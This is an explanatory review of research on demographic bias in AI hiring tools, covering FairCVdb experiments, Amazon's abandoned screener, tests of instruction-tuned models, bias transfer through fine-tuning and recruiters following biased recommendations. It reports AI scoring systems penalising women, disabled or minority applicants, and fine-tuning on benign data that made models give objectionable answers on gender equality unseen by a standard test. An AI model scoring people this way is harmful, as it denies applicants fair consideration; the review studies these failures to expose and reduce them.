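
A model that can detect gender does not necessarily use it to score people. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* by training the same tool twice on the same profiles, changing only the labels.

Their data set, FairCVdb, contains 24,000 synthetic profiles. Each has a short biography drawn from real ones on the web, seven ratings for attributes such as education, experience and language skills, and two scores. The neutral score is a weighted sum of the ratings and the person's field of work, with weights from human resources experts. The gender-biased score applies a penalty to women, as an earlier paper on the data set, *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), explains. A woman therefore gets a lower gender-biased score than a man with the same neutral score.

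The researchers used two frozen language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and trained only the scoring layers. The language model turned each biography into 768 numbers, and a small network combined these with the ratings to predict the score. Gender was not among the inputs. After training on 19,200 profiles, the tool ranked the other 4,800, and the researchers examined its top 500. They also computed recall, which here is the share of the 500 people with the best neutral scores who made the tool's shortlist. The results with BERT, including two attempted repairs, were:

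| Training | Women's share of top 500 | Impact ratio | Recall, men | Recall, women | Recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral scores | 51.4% | 0.95 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 0.44 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 0.97 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 0.85 | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

Half of the 500 best candidates were women. The tool shortlisted 199 of these 250 women when trained on neutral scores and 137 when trained on biased ones. With the biased scores, it also found fewer of the best candidates overall. RoBERTa gave similar results, with women's share falling from 52.2% to 33.0% and their recall from 77.2% to 56.0%.

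The researchers also plotted the output of the first trained layer, a list of 300 numbers per profile. The profiles formed clusters by field of work when the labels were neutral, but with biased labels those clusters broke up and most profiles fell into two regions, one for each gender. The frozen language model output the same information in both cases, but the biased labels made gender useful for lowering the loss, so the trained layer learned to extract it.

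The experiment isolates the effect of the labels well, but its setup differs considerably from a real hiring tool. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are very small by current standards. The profiles are synthetic, and the bias came from a penalty inserted by rule, which is probably easier to learn than the uneven habits of many recruiters. The biographies in the first two rows of the table also still contained names and pronouns, so those rows show only that a model can learn a penalty through text that includes these obvious signs.

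Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) ran that missing test in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They used the same data set and biased scores with nine embedding models, two of them from OpenAI, and compared the original biographies with versions that lacked names, pronouns and titles. A classifier identified gender at least 96.9% of the time from the originals and 74.5% to 80.2% of the time from the edited versions.

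They then trained scoring tools on the biased scores and checked how many of the 100 best candidates, by neutral score, reached each tool's top 100. With the original text, the tools' top 100s included 90% to 98% of the men who belonged there and 35% to 47% of the women. With scrubbed text, they included 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women. Scrubbing removed much of the gap, but a clear gap remained with every embedding model, even though the selection procedure favored versions with similar score distributions for men and women. An employer could not run the same check, because it would have only the biased scores.

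### Masking words and adversarial training

The two repairs in the table also used the biased scores as labels. For the first, Peña and colleagues listed the words that most influenced the biased tool's output for men and for women in each field of work. They found these words with attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Attribution can also serve as a check before release. The women's lists included openly gendered words as well as "children", "family" and "husband". The researchers masked the suspect words and the names, then retrained the tool. Women's share of the shortlist returned to about half, even with the same biased labels.

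The second repair, adversarial training, leaves the text alone and changes what the network retains. The researchers attached a small classifier that tries to predict gender from the 300 numbers in the first trained layer. The training objective was

L = L_score + λ · I(z; h)

where L_score is the error in predicting the score, h is the layer's output, z is gender, and I(z; h) is their mutual information, a measure of how much h reveals about z. The constant λ, here 0.1, sets how much that matters relative to accuracy. As the classifier learns to find gender, training also pushes the layer toward outputs on which the classifier fails.

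Adversarial training raised BERT's impact ratio from 0.44 to 0.85, just above the four-fifths mark, and the model identified more of the best candidates than any other version. Masking brought the ratio closer to 1, but the model identified fewer of the best candidates. Adversarial training did not remove gender entirely, since the plots still showed men and women separated within each field of work.

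Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that scrubbing, or deleting words from the biographies, generally left a smaller gap between men and women than adversarial training on the original text, which raised women's recall to between 49% and 69%. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text narrowed the gap with some embedding models and widened it with others. They recommend adversarial training as a supplement to scrubbing, not a substitute.

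Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks on Twitter messages for tasks such as telling positive messages from negative ones, and used adversarial training to hide the writer's race, gender or age. During training, the accuracy of the built-in classifier that predicted the hidden attribute fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished network's output, predicted race with 56.0% accuracy in one task and 63.1% in another, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. On messages that the network had not seen in training, accuracy for race in the first task rose to 59.7%. A larger or stronger built-in classifier helped somewhat, but no variant removed all the demographic information. The networks had learned to defeat one particular classifier, so a developer who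 checks only that classifier will overestimate how much information was removed.

Their experiment also shows that unequal labels can make a network encode more about the group. Before any adversarial training, a newly trained classifier correctly identified race 64.5% of the time from the encoding of a network trained on data in which race and sentiment were unrelated. When the researchers rearranged the data so that most positive messages came from one race and most negative messages from the other, the figure rose to 73.5%. They tested the classifier on balanced data, so it could not succeed by detecting sentiment alone.

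Deleting more words eventually hurts the screening model's predictions, because many words that reveal gender also describe people's work. Parasurama and Sedoc fine-tuned a second BigBird model to predict whether applicants got a callback, then removed the most gender-revealing features from the test résumés in stages. They could lower gender detection to about 0.70 without hurting the callback predictions. Removing 40,000 features lowered it to 0.54, close to guessing, but left the screening model useless. They also tried word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender stereotypes, but these lowered gender detection only from 0.68 to 0.67.

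Even the figure of 0.70 may understate how much information about gender remained, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier after each round of deletion. A new classifier might have found other clues, as one did in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. Parasurama and Sedoc also report how accurately the screening model predicted callbacks, but not whether it scored comparable men and women differently.

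Both of Peña and colleagues' repairs required knowing each person's gender, either to compile the word lists or to train the added classifier. A company that deletes all group data to protect applicants would need to get it from another source to make such repairs. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys point out that judging a tool by its agreement with past decisions can also discourage repairs, because a repaired tool may agree less with biased labels.

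### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon built, then dropped, the best-known tool that learned from proxies. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes programs that a team had been developing since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the programs learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

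In 2015 it emerged that Amazon's recruiting tool did not rate applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that included phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or came from graduates of women's colleges, according to The Week's *Amazon axes 'sexist' AI recruiting tool*. Parasurama and Sedoc also mention subtler cues, such as the verbs "executed" and "captured", which men used more often.

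Amazon changed the programs to treat the women-related terms as neutral, but it gave up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out that the programs would find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The Reuters story printed in Arab News as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) adds that the tool's results were almost random.

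Amazon declined to discuss the technology but said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The press accounts do not give the size of the penalty, describe the test that exposed it, or make clear what label the programs learned to predict. The label matters because a mostly male pool of applicants does not by itself produce a penalty. If recruiters had advanced men and equally qualified women at the same rate, the word "women's" would not have predicted rejection. A penalty could arise if the recruiters had favored men, or if the developers had treated past résumés as examples of good candidates, so that anything rare among them counted against an applicant. Amazon found proxies in its own tool and did not trust its repair, but the case cannot show which kind of training data led the tool to use them. The programs also predate today's language models.

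### Models that have not learned from hiring decisions

General-purpose models can also infer group membership from anonymized résumés. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, first released March 2026) tested 18 models from eight providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers prompted the models without fine-tuning them on hiring data, so the results do not measure what a model learns from past hiring decisions.

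Researchers collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore and had a language model write one résumé for each, without a name. They then made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, and changed nothing else. The added entries suggested one of eight groups: men or women who were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. One of the Chinese male versions, for instance, listed Mandarin and a robotics club. Models asked to guess the group did so almost perfectly, with macro-F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

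In one test, each model compared a variant with the original résumé, which lacked the added section, and could declare a tie. The researchers counted a win as 1 and a tie as one half. Averaged over the 18 models, the win rates of the best-treated and worst-treated of the eight groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. In gender-balanced occupations, Chinese variants had an average win rate of 64.8% and Indian variants 58.0%. All four ethnicities had win rates above 50%, probably because the added section made a résumé look more complete, so the differences between groups are more informative than the win rates.

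In another test, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The average gap was 6.3 points. Chinese men most often came first in both tests, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to come last. Asking the models for a short explanation before the answer raised the average gap to 7.2 points in both tests, though the effect varied by model.

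Hobbies and activities can suggest skills, so the researchers also ran four of the models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four, but the gap between ethnicities ranged from 0.8 points with Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but Mandarin might be useful in many Singapore workplaces, so part of the gap could reflect a judgment about skills. The researchers also made the added details deliberately stereotypical, and they present their figures as a stress test, not an estimate of real discrimination.

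*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether models could infer a candidate's background when every résumé listed English as the only language. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 620 versions whose community work, activities and interests suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none. Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. The models were always right when the cues were explicit, but their success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the cues were faint.

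Yet Chen and Xiao found no detectable penalty. When the models scored the résumés for a job, any difference that the minority groups shared relative to the Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlist recommendations could hardly have revealed a gap. The scores are better evidence that these models could infer a candidate's background without lowering the score because of it.

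That result does not show what the same models would do after fine-tuning on biased decisions. In Peña and colleagues' experiment, models given the same text produced a balanced shortlist when trained on neutral labels and a mostly male one when trained on biased labels.

Training on hiring outcomes does not always produce a wide gap between racial groups. Anzenberg and colleagues gave masked résumés to Eightfold's Match Score, which was trained on such outcomes, and to nine general models without fine-tuning. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 for Match Score and between 0.640 and 0.809 for the others. The applicants were real people with different qualifications, so the ratios may reflect those differences as well as any demographic penalty. Match Score's result could come from the safeguards that Eightfold says it built in, or from training on hiring decisions that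 contained little racial bias.

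## How hiring data combine with biases the model already has

Employers rarely train a model from scratch. They fine-tune an existing model on their hiring records, and that model already responds to names, hobbies and other signs of group membership. If the fine-tuned model treats groups unequally, the cause may be the hiring records, the earlier training or both. A developer who fixes the wrong one will leave the disparity in place.

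In principle, fine-tuning should replace the model's earlier biases with the patterns in the hiring records, because the training loss has the same minimum whatever scores the model gave at the start. Real training often stops before reaching that minimum, since the employer may have few records or may freeze most of the model's weights. And if the records contain no names, training on them doesn't directly correct a model whose scores already depend on names.

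### What instruction-tuned models do before they see any hiring data

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured bias in models that they had not fine-tuned on hiring data. They tested 20 instruction-tuned and 9 pre-trained models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 fictitious candidates, drawing education, experience and skills from public labor statistics. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not, and stated these attributes in a block near the top. The model then read the job requirements and two résumés from different candidates, in random order, and chose one. Each model made 70,800 choices.

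The two candidates in a pair also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the influences:

log [ P(select i) / P(select j) ] = Σ β_d Δd + δ·ΔX + λ Δp

Here Δd is the difference between candidates i and j in membership of group d, ΔX their differences in qualifications, and Δp their difference in position on the page. The coefficient β_d measures how much group membership alone affects the choice. For women it averaged 0.119 across the instruction-tuned models, and since e^0.119 is about 1.13, these models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Given one such man and one such woman, they would pick the woman about 53 times in 100. They selected Black candidates 8% more often than identical White ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than identical non-disabled ones.

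All 20 instruction-tuned models favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. Gao and colleagues, however, found the opposite racial gap in the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The effect of disability varied more from model to model. By contrast, human employers in the summary of field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled ones. They gave women 4% more positive responses than men.

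To find out which stage of training produced these effects, the researchers compared ten instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained counterparts. Both models in a pair have the same architecture and, in nearly every case, the same pre-training, so a difference between them should come from the later training. That training covers both following instructions and observing social norms, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

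By this comparison, instruction tuning increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the disability penalty by 152%. Those percentages need context. The pre-trained models chose almost at random, and instruction tuning also raised the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Dividing each group's coefficient by the coefficient for a year of work experience shows how much experience would offset the effect:

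| Group | Coefficient, pre-trained | Coefficient, instruction-tuned | In years of experience, pre-trained | In years of experience, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.026 | +0.126 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Black candidates | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.087 | −0.37 | −0.22 |

Measured this way, the advantages grew only modestly and the disability penalty shrank. The pattern is the same when education, grades or skills are used for comparison. So most of the amplification comes from the model responding more strongly to everything in a résumé, including the candidate's group. The absolute effect still matters to applicants, because it determines how often their group membership decides the outcome.

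The effects also depend on the rest of the résumé. The coefficients from the matched pairs imply that, for candidates without work experience, an instruction-tuned model's preference for women falls by nearly half, from 0.149 to 0.080, while the disability penalty nearly doubles, from 0.089 to 0.173. A disabled candidate with no experience would be about 16% less likely to win a comparison than an identical non-disabled one. Many applicants for entry-level jobs have no work experience.

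Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample with fully public training data. Its instruction-tuning data include 110,295 examples about safety. Of these, 4.6% mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race. A language model classified the examples, and human annotators agreed with it at least 98% of the time.

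The researchers also changed one candidate's stated group, recorded how the model's internal numbers changed at each layer, and measured how far that change pointed toward selecting the candidate. At the last layer of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3, instruction tuning had shifted the effect of the label "female" by 0.267 toward selection and that of "Black" by 0.440, but it had shifted the effect of "disabled" by 0.083 away from selection. This fits the idea that the training data include too little about disability, though the researchers did not test that directly by retraining Olmo-3 with more examples about it.

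Other work also suggests that fairness training for one group doesn't automatically help another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training aimed at gender bias raised average accuracy on a set of fairness questions by about 3% in three models, but accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three.

Real résumés seldom state race, gender or disability as plainly as the ones in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and a model may treat indirect signs differently. When Tan and colleagues tested such signs, Chinese men most often fared best. The two experiments used different models and résumés from different countries, but a single model could still favor women when a résumé includes the word "female" and also favor résumés that list pastimes more common among men.

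### The bias transfer hypothesis

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that social biases in a pre-trained model carry over into the tools developers fine-tune from it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. In one task, which resembled résumé screening, they fine-tuned the model on more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed, to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. For each occupation, they compared how often the model was right about people whose biographies had used "she" and those whose biographies had used "he".

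Before fine-tuning the model, researchers added random noise to its word embeddings, subtracted the part of the embeddings that encodes gender, or skipped pre-training and started from random weights. None of these changes made much difference to the disparities after fine-tuning. With gender subtracted, the model still recognized surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography had used "he". The disparities across occupations in a model without pre-training correlated at 0.93 with those in the ordinary model.

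The fine-tuning data predicted the disparities far better than the pre-trained model's gender associations did. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was correlated with a 6.5% increase in accuracy for women relative to men. A large change in the pre-trained model's gender associations was correlated with a change of only 0.5%.

The researchers tried balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies within each occupation, but this hardly changed the disparities in the pre-trained model. In their second task, flagging toxic comments, the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups. Removing every mention of words such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data eliminated this pattern of errors in a model without pre-training but left it almost unchanged in a pre-trained model. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned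 from the web to associate such words with toxicity.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks with BERT and reached similar conclusions, including that balancing failed. They then searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she", proxies that balancing had left in the biographies, and deleted the top 75. After they fine-tuned BERT on the edited text, the disparity was smaller in every occupation.

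Early results differed. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tried reducing a model's bias with an extra round of fine-tuning before adapting it to other tasks. Steed and colleagues acknowledge that this can help in the later tasks, so how a developer reduces the earlier bias may matter.

Image classifiers provide the clearest cases of earlier bias surviving fine-tuning. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using data in which 80% of the old faces were men's and 80% of the young faces were women's. They then fine-tuned it on only women's faces, half of them old and half young. The network still tended to classify men as old, whether the researchers had retrained only its last layer or all its weights.

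The mathematics of a simple scorer explains why. Suppose it multiplies each feature in a list x by a weight in a list w, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability, σ(w·x). For an example with label y, the gradient of the training loss is

( σ(w·x) − y ) x

and training changes the weights in proportion to it. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its part of the gradient is always zero, and its weight never changes. A scorer that starts with a preference for certain names will therefore keep it after training on records without names. In a large network the features share weights, so the old preference may drift, but nothing in the records specifically corrects it.

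Salman and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on data that included the biased feature. They first trained networks on pictures in which a yellow square appeared only on dogs, which made the networks sensitive to yellow squares. Then they fine-tuned the networks on new pictures with squares scattered at random across all categories. This removed the sensitivity when they retrained every weight, but not when they retrained only the last layer.

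These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Steed and colleagues trained all of RoBERTa's weights on a large set of examples, and the biographies contained plenty of information about gender and occupation. The main exception came when they deleted identity terms from the fine-tuning data. The model then had no relevant examples to learn from, and the earlier bias survived, as it did in the face classifiers. This suggests that a large set of hiring records will outweigh a model's earlier bias where the records contain relevant examples and the developer trains the whole model. Earlier bias should matter more when the developer trains only a scoring layer on a frozen model, and for groups or signals that are rare in the records. None of these experiments tested LoRA.

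The biography task also differs from hiring in its labels. A surgeon's biography was correctly labeled "surgeon" whether it had used "he" or "she". The disparity arose because some occupations had few women and people wrote about them in different words. In biased hiring records, the labels are wrong for one group. This probably strengthens the influence of the fine-tuning data, but the biography experiments do not test it.

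*Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, compared the biases of generative language models before and after researchers adapted them with prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for gender in a task about whom a pronoun refers to, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. An employer that only writes a prompt should therefore expect to inherit the model's biases. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models*, notes that previous tests had fine-tuned masked models, which learn by filling in missing words. *Bias after Prompting* doesn't show what fine-tuning would do to the generative models it tested.

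### Whether fine-tuning weakens earlier fairness training

Fine-tuning can change how a model treats groups even when the new data contain no discrimination. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations and tested 235 of the resulting versions with questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a boy and a girl talk to their math teacher after class, and the model must say who is bad at math. The right answer is "unknown" unless a further sentence shows who it is.

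Fairness declined overall. On the questions without enough information, a quarter of the fine-tuned versions lost 13 percentage points or more of accuracy, and a quarter of the Llama versions lost at least 30. Qwen declined least. LoRA caused smaller declines than methods that train an artificial prompt and leave the network unchanged. IA³, which only rescales some of the network's internal signals, caused no significant decline. In a smaller follow-up, fine-tuning on computer code also lowered accuracy on the questions without enough information.

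The researchers also found stronger bias on questions that did contain the answer. This is better evidence of increased prejudice than the drop in "unknown" answers, because a model can stop answering "unknown" without becoming more prejudiced. A résumé screener that learns to answer only "yes" or "no" may be at particular risk because it gets no practice in withholding judgment, though the researchers did not train one.

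A model's size also seems to affect how much bias fine-tuning adds. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) fine-tuned nine small language models with LoRA on commonsense questions, which raised bias by up to about 20% in the smallest models but left the somewhat larger ones near balance.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found a larger change related to gender. They fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 questions and answers from farming and animal breeding, where choosing animals by sex is normal. Then they asked the models about equality between men and women, including fairness at work. A judging model rated 0.6% to 3.4% of the answers objectionable before the training and 29.2% to 51.1% afterwards. The rate stayed below 2% on a standard test of general misbehavior, so a developer who ran only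 that test would have missed the change.

The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably inflates the figures. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Adding good answers from the affected subject to the privacy training data helped, but adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even at four times the number of training examples. The experiment measured written advice, not choices between applicants, but it still shows that reading the training data for objectionable examples is not enough to predict how the model will treat people.

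Weakening a model's fairness training does not always hurt the groups that training was meant to protect. If fine-tuning only undid instruction tuning, Wang and colleagues' results would predict less preference for women and Black candidates and a smaller absolute penalty for disabled ones. The model would also become worse at judging qualifications.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would fine-tune a current language model on real or deliberately biased hiring decisions and measure the demographic penalty before and after, but no one appears to have published one. Of the closest studies, Anzenberg and colleagues compared different companies' models, Peña and colleagues left the language models frozen, and Parasurama and Sedoc did not report whether their callback model penalized either gender.

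In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could take a pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned version and fine-tune each on the same applications, once with fair labels and once with biased ones. They could then compare all six models on résumés that differ only in signs of group membership. The difference between the models trained on fair and on biased labels would measure how much the hiring records contribute. Any penalty that remained after training on fair labels would come from the earlier training or from side effects of fine-tuning. Fair labels are hard to obtain for real records, because nobody knows for certain whom an unbiased recruiter would have advanced.

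Any current estimate of how much the hiring data and the model's existing biases each contribute to bias in a modern screening tool is extrapolated from older models, other tasks or images. The direction of the combined effect is also uncertain, because a model's earlier preferences can counteract the bias in an employer's records.

### A hypothetical case in which the biases cancel

In the earlier example, two groups are equally qualified, and a student society appears on 80% of B's résumés and 10% of A's. After fine-tuning on the biased records, with all names deleted, the model scores members of the society 8.5 points lower, which leaves B's average score 5.9 points below A's.

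Suppose that the original model added 5.9 points to any résumé with a name typical of group B, and that everyone in B has such a name and nobody in A does. Fine-tuning leaves this bonus unchanged because the records contain no names, though the applications that the finished tool receives do. As before, qualifications move each score by up to 20 points either way, and the cut-off is 40%.

| Applicants | Number | Average score | Share advanced |
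|---|---|---|---|
| A, outside the society | 900 | 37.8% | 44.5% |
| A, in the society | 100 | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| B, outside the society | 200 | 43.8% | 59.4% |
| B, in the society | 800 | 35.3% | 38.2% |
| All of A | 1,000 | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| All of B | 1,000 | 37.0% | 42.4% |

The impact ratio is exactly 1, yet the chance of advancing ranges from 23.3% to 59.4% among four sets of equally qualified applicants. The 100 people in A who belong to the society do worst, since they get the penalty without the bonus. Most of group B also does worse than most of group A, but the 200 members of B outside the society advance often enough to make the two groups' average rates equal.

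Changing only the name on a résumé would suggest that the tool favors B, because a name typical of B raises the chance of advancing by 14.8 percentage points. Changing only the society would reveal the penalty. If the employer then hid names from the tool, a common fairness measure, the bonus would disappear but the penalty would remain, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.65, its level in the earlier example.

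A change in the applicants would also end the balance. If the employer used the same tool in a city where only 40% of B's applicants belonged to the society, the tool would advance 51% of B and 42% of A.

*PopResume* (2026) proposes an audit that separates two ways group membership can affect a résumé's score, through job-related qualifications such as education and work experience, and through proxies such as names and addresses. That would help auditors distinguish a real difference in qualifications from discrimination. But in this example the bonus and the penalty both come through proxies, so an auditor would have to measure the effects of the name and the society separately to find either the bonus or the penalty.

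Nobody has documented a real tool in which the two effects cancel, and exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Partial cancellation is more plausible for race, because Wang and colleagues found that current models favor candidates described as Black, while employers in field experiments have tended to favor White applicants. For disability, both models and employers disadvantage disabled applicants on average, so fine-tuning on past decisions is more likely to increase the model's penalty than to offset it.

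## Recruiters who follow the tool, and retraining on its choices

Once an employer starts using a screening tool, the tool influences the records later used to retrain it. It ranks some applicants at the top, recruiters mostly read and accept those applications, and the employer stores the results. When the vendor retrains the model, these results become the new labels. They look like independent human decisions, but the tool determined which applicants the recruiters considered.

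In the student society example, the first model scored applicants outside the society at 37.8% and members at 29.3%. A cut-off at 33% removed all 900 members, 800 of them from group B. Suppose 2,000 similar people apply the next year, and the recruiters have stopped discriminating and would advance 40% of each group. They see only the 1,100 applicants outside the society and advance 440 of them. The vendor then retrains the model on both years' records.

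If the vendor leaves out the 900 people whom no recruiter saw, the score for members stays at 29.3%, because all the evidence about them comes from the first year. If the vendor instead counts the 900 as rejected, the score for members falls to 14.7%. The score for everyone else rises to 38.9% in both cases. The gap between members and others therefore grows from 8.5 points to 9.6 in the first case and 24.2 in the second, although every human decision in the second year was fair. Members stay below the cut-off either way, so the third year's records will also lack recruiter decisions about them.

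An interview can expose a tool's mistake in recommending a weak applicant, and the next model can learn from it, but the records contain no evidence of the mistake when the tool rejects a strong applicant. Human screening also produces selective labels, but recruiters sometimes interview people they would usually reject, and Cowgill's model may have learned from those exceptions. A tool that applies one cut-off to everybody removes most of those exceptions.

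The missing applicants can also distort the vendor's tests. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes the same problem in software that recommends products or films, where users give feedback only on recommended items. Adding that feedback to the training data makes neglected items even scarcer in it, and adding it to the test data biases the evaluation. Similarly, a hiring vendor that tests a new model on last year's shortlist would not test it on the people the old model wrongly excluded.

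Some people may stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which a system's decisions change who enters the pool, until one group may disappear from it. Routine monitoring of selection rates would miss this loss because the rates include only people who apply.

### How closely people follow biased advice

The loop is strongest if recruiters accept whatever the tool recommends. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this, using 528 participants recruited online in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. Names and memberships of student and heritage groups signaled race, and all the names were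 men's. These four candidates were about equally qualified, while the fifth was plainly unsuitable. A participant who avoided the fifth therefore had to pick two candidates of one race and one of the other.

Participants did the first round without advice. In three more rounds they saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI system, that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers set the recommendations in advance, basing the moderate level of bias on the racial preferences of three real embedding models. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. After excluding rounds in which someone chose the unsuitable candidate or an error affected the recommendations, the researchers had 1,526 decisions to analyze.

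The table compares how often the advice favored White candidates with the estimated chance that participants chose a White majority:

| Advice | High-status jobs, advice | High-status jobs, participants | Low-status jobs, advice | Low-status jobs, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favors White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
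| Always favors White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favors the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Always favors the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices differed significantly from the advice only when the bias was complete, and even then they stayed close to the advice. In seven of the eight biased conditions, participants' choices differed significantly from those people made without advice. The exception was advice moderately biased against White candidates for low-status jobs.

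The four main candidates were about equally good, so the experiment can't show whether participants would also have followed advice to choose a clearly weaker one. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Still, a slight demographic penalty matters most in close decisions like these, and real recruiters may have even less time to think. Li and colleagues cite a study of software hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

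One possible remedy was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures to gauge how strongly they link race with status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test before screening, rather than after, chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. For example, they chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The overall interaction was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. This general shift away from stereotypes also doesn't establish that people relied less on the tool.

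Participants who doubted the advice resisted its bias only in some cases. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when completely biased advice matched stereotypes, recommending White candidates for high-status jobs and the others for low-status ones. When the advice was equally biased in the opposite direction, their choices changed by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often followed it, which complicates the argument in an article from MIT Sloan, a business school, that people find an algorithm's ranking hard to challenge because it seems neutral.

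### Human review as a safeguard

Other evidence on how recruiters treat such advice is mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, but the advice people say they trust may differ from the advice they follow. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether human reviewers increase or reduce a tool's bias.

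Employers therefore can't rely on human review to remove the bias. Reviewers may side with the tool in close cases, and they can't help applicants whose files they never open. Their agreement with the tool is also weak evidence that it is right, since they saw its advice before deciding. But telling recruiters to overrule the tool more often could make hiring worse. Li and colleagues cite research in which firms made worse hires when managers made exceptions to an algorithm's suggestions.

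Wilson and colleagues would keep people in the process, partly for accountability, but evaluate the tool and its users together. An employer could also ask recruiters to judge a random sample of all applications, including those below the cut-off, before they see any scores. That would produce labels the tool had not influenced, though the labels would still reflect the recruiters' biases.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

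When applicants are chosen for interviews at random, many of them resemble people already in the records. *Hiring as Exploration*, by Li and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies*, uses a scoring bonus to give more of the interviews to applicants unlike those in the records.

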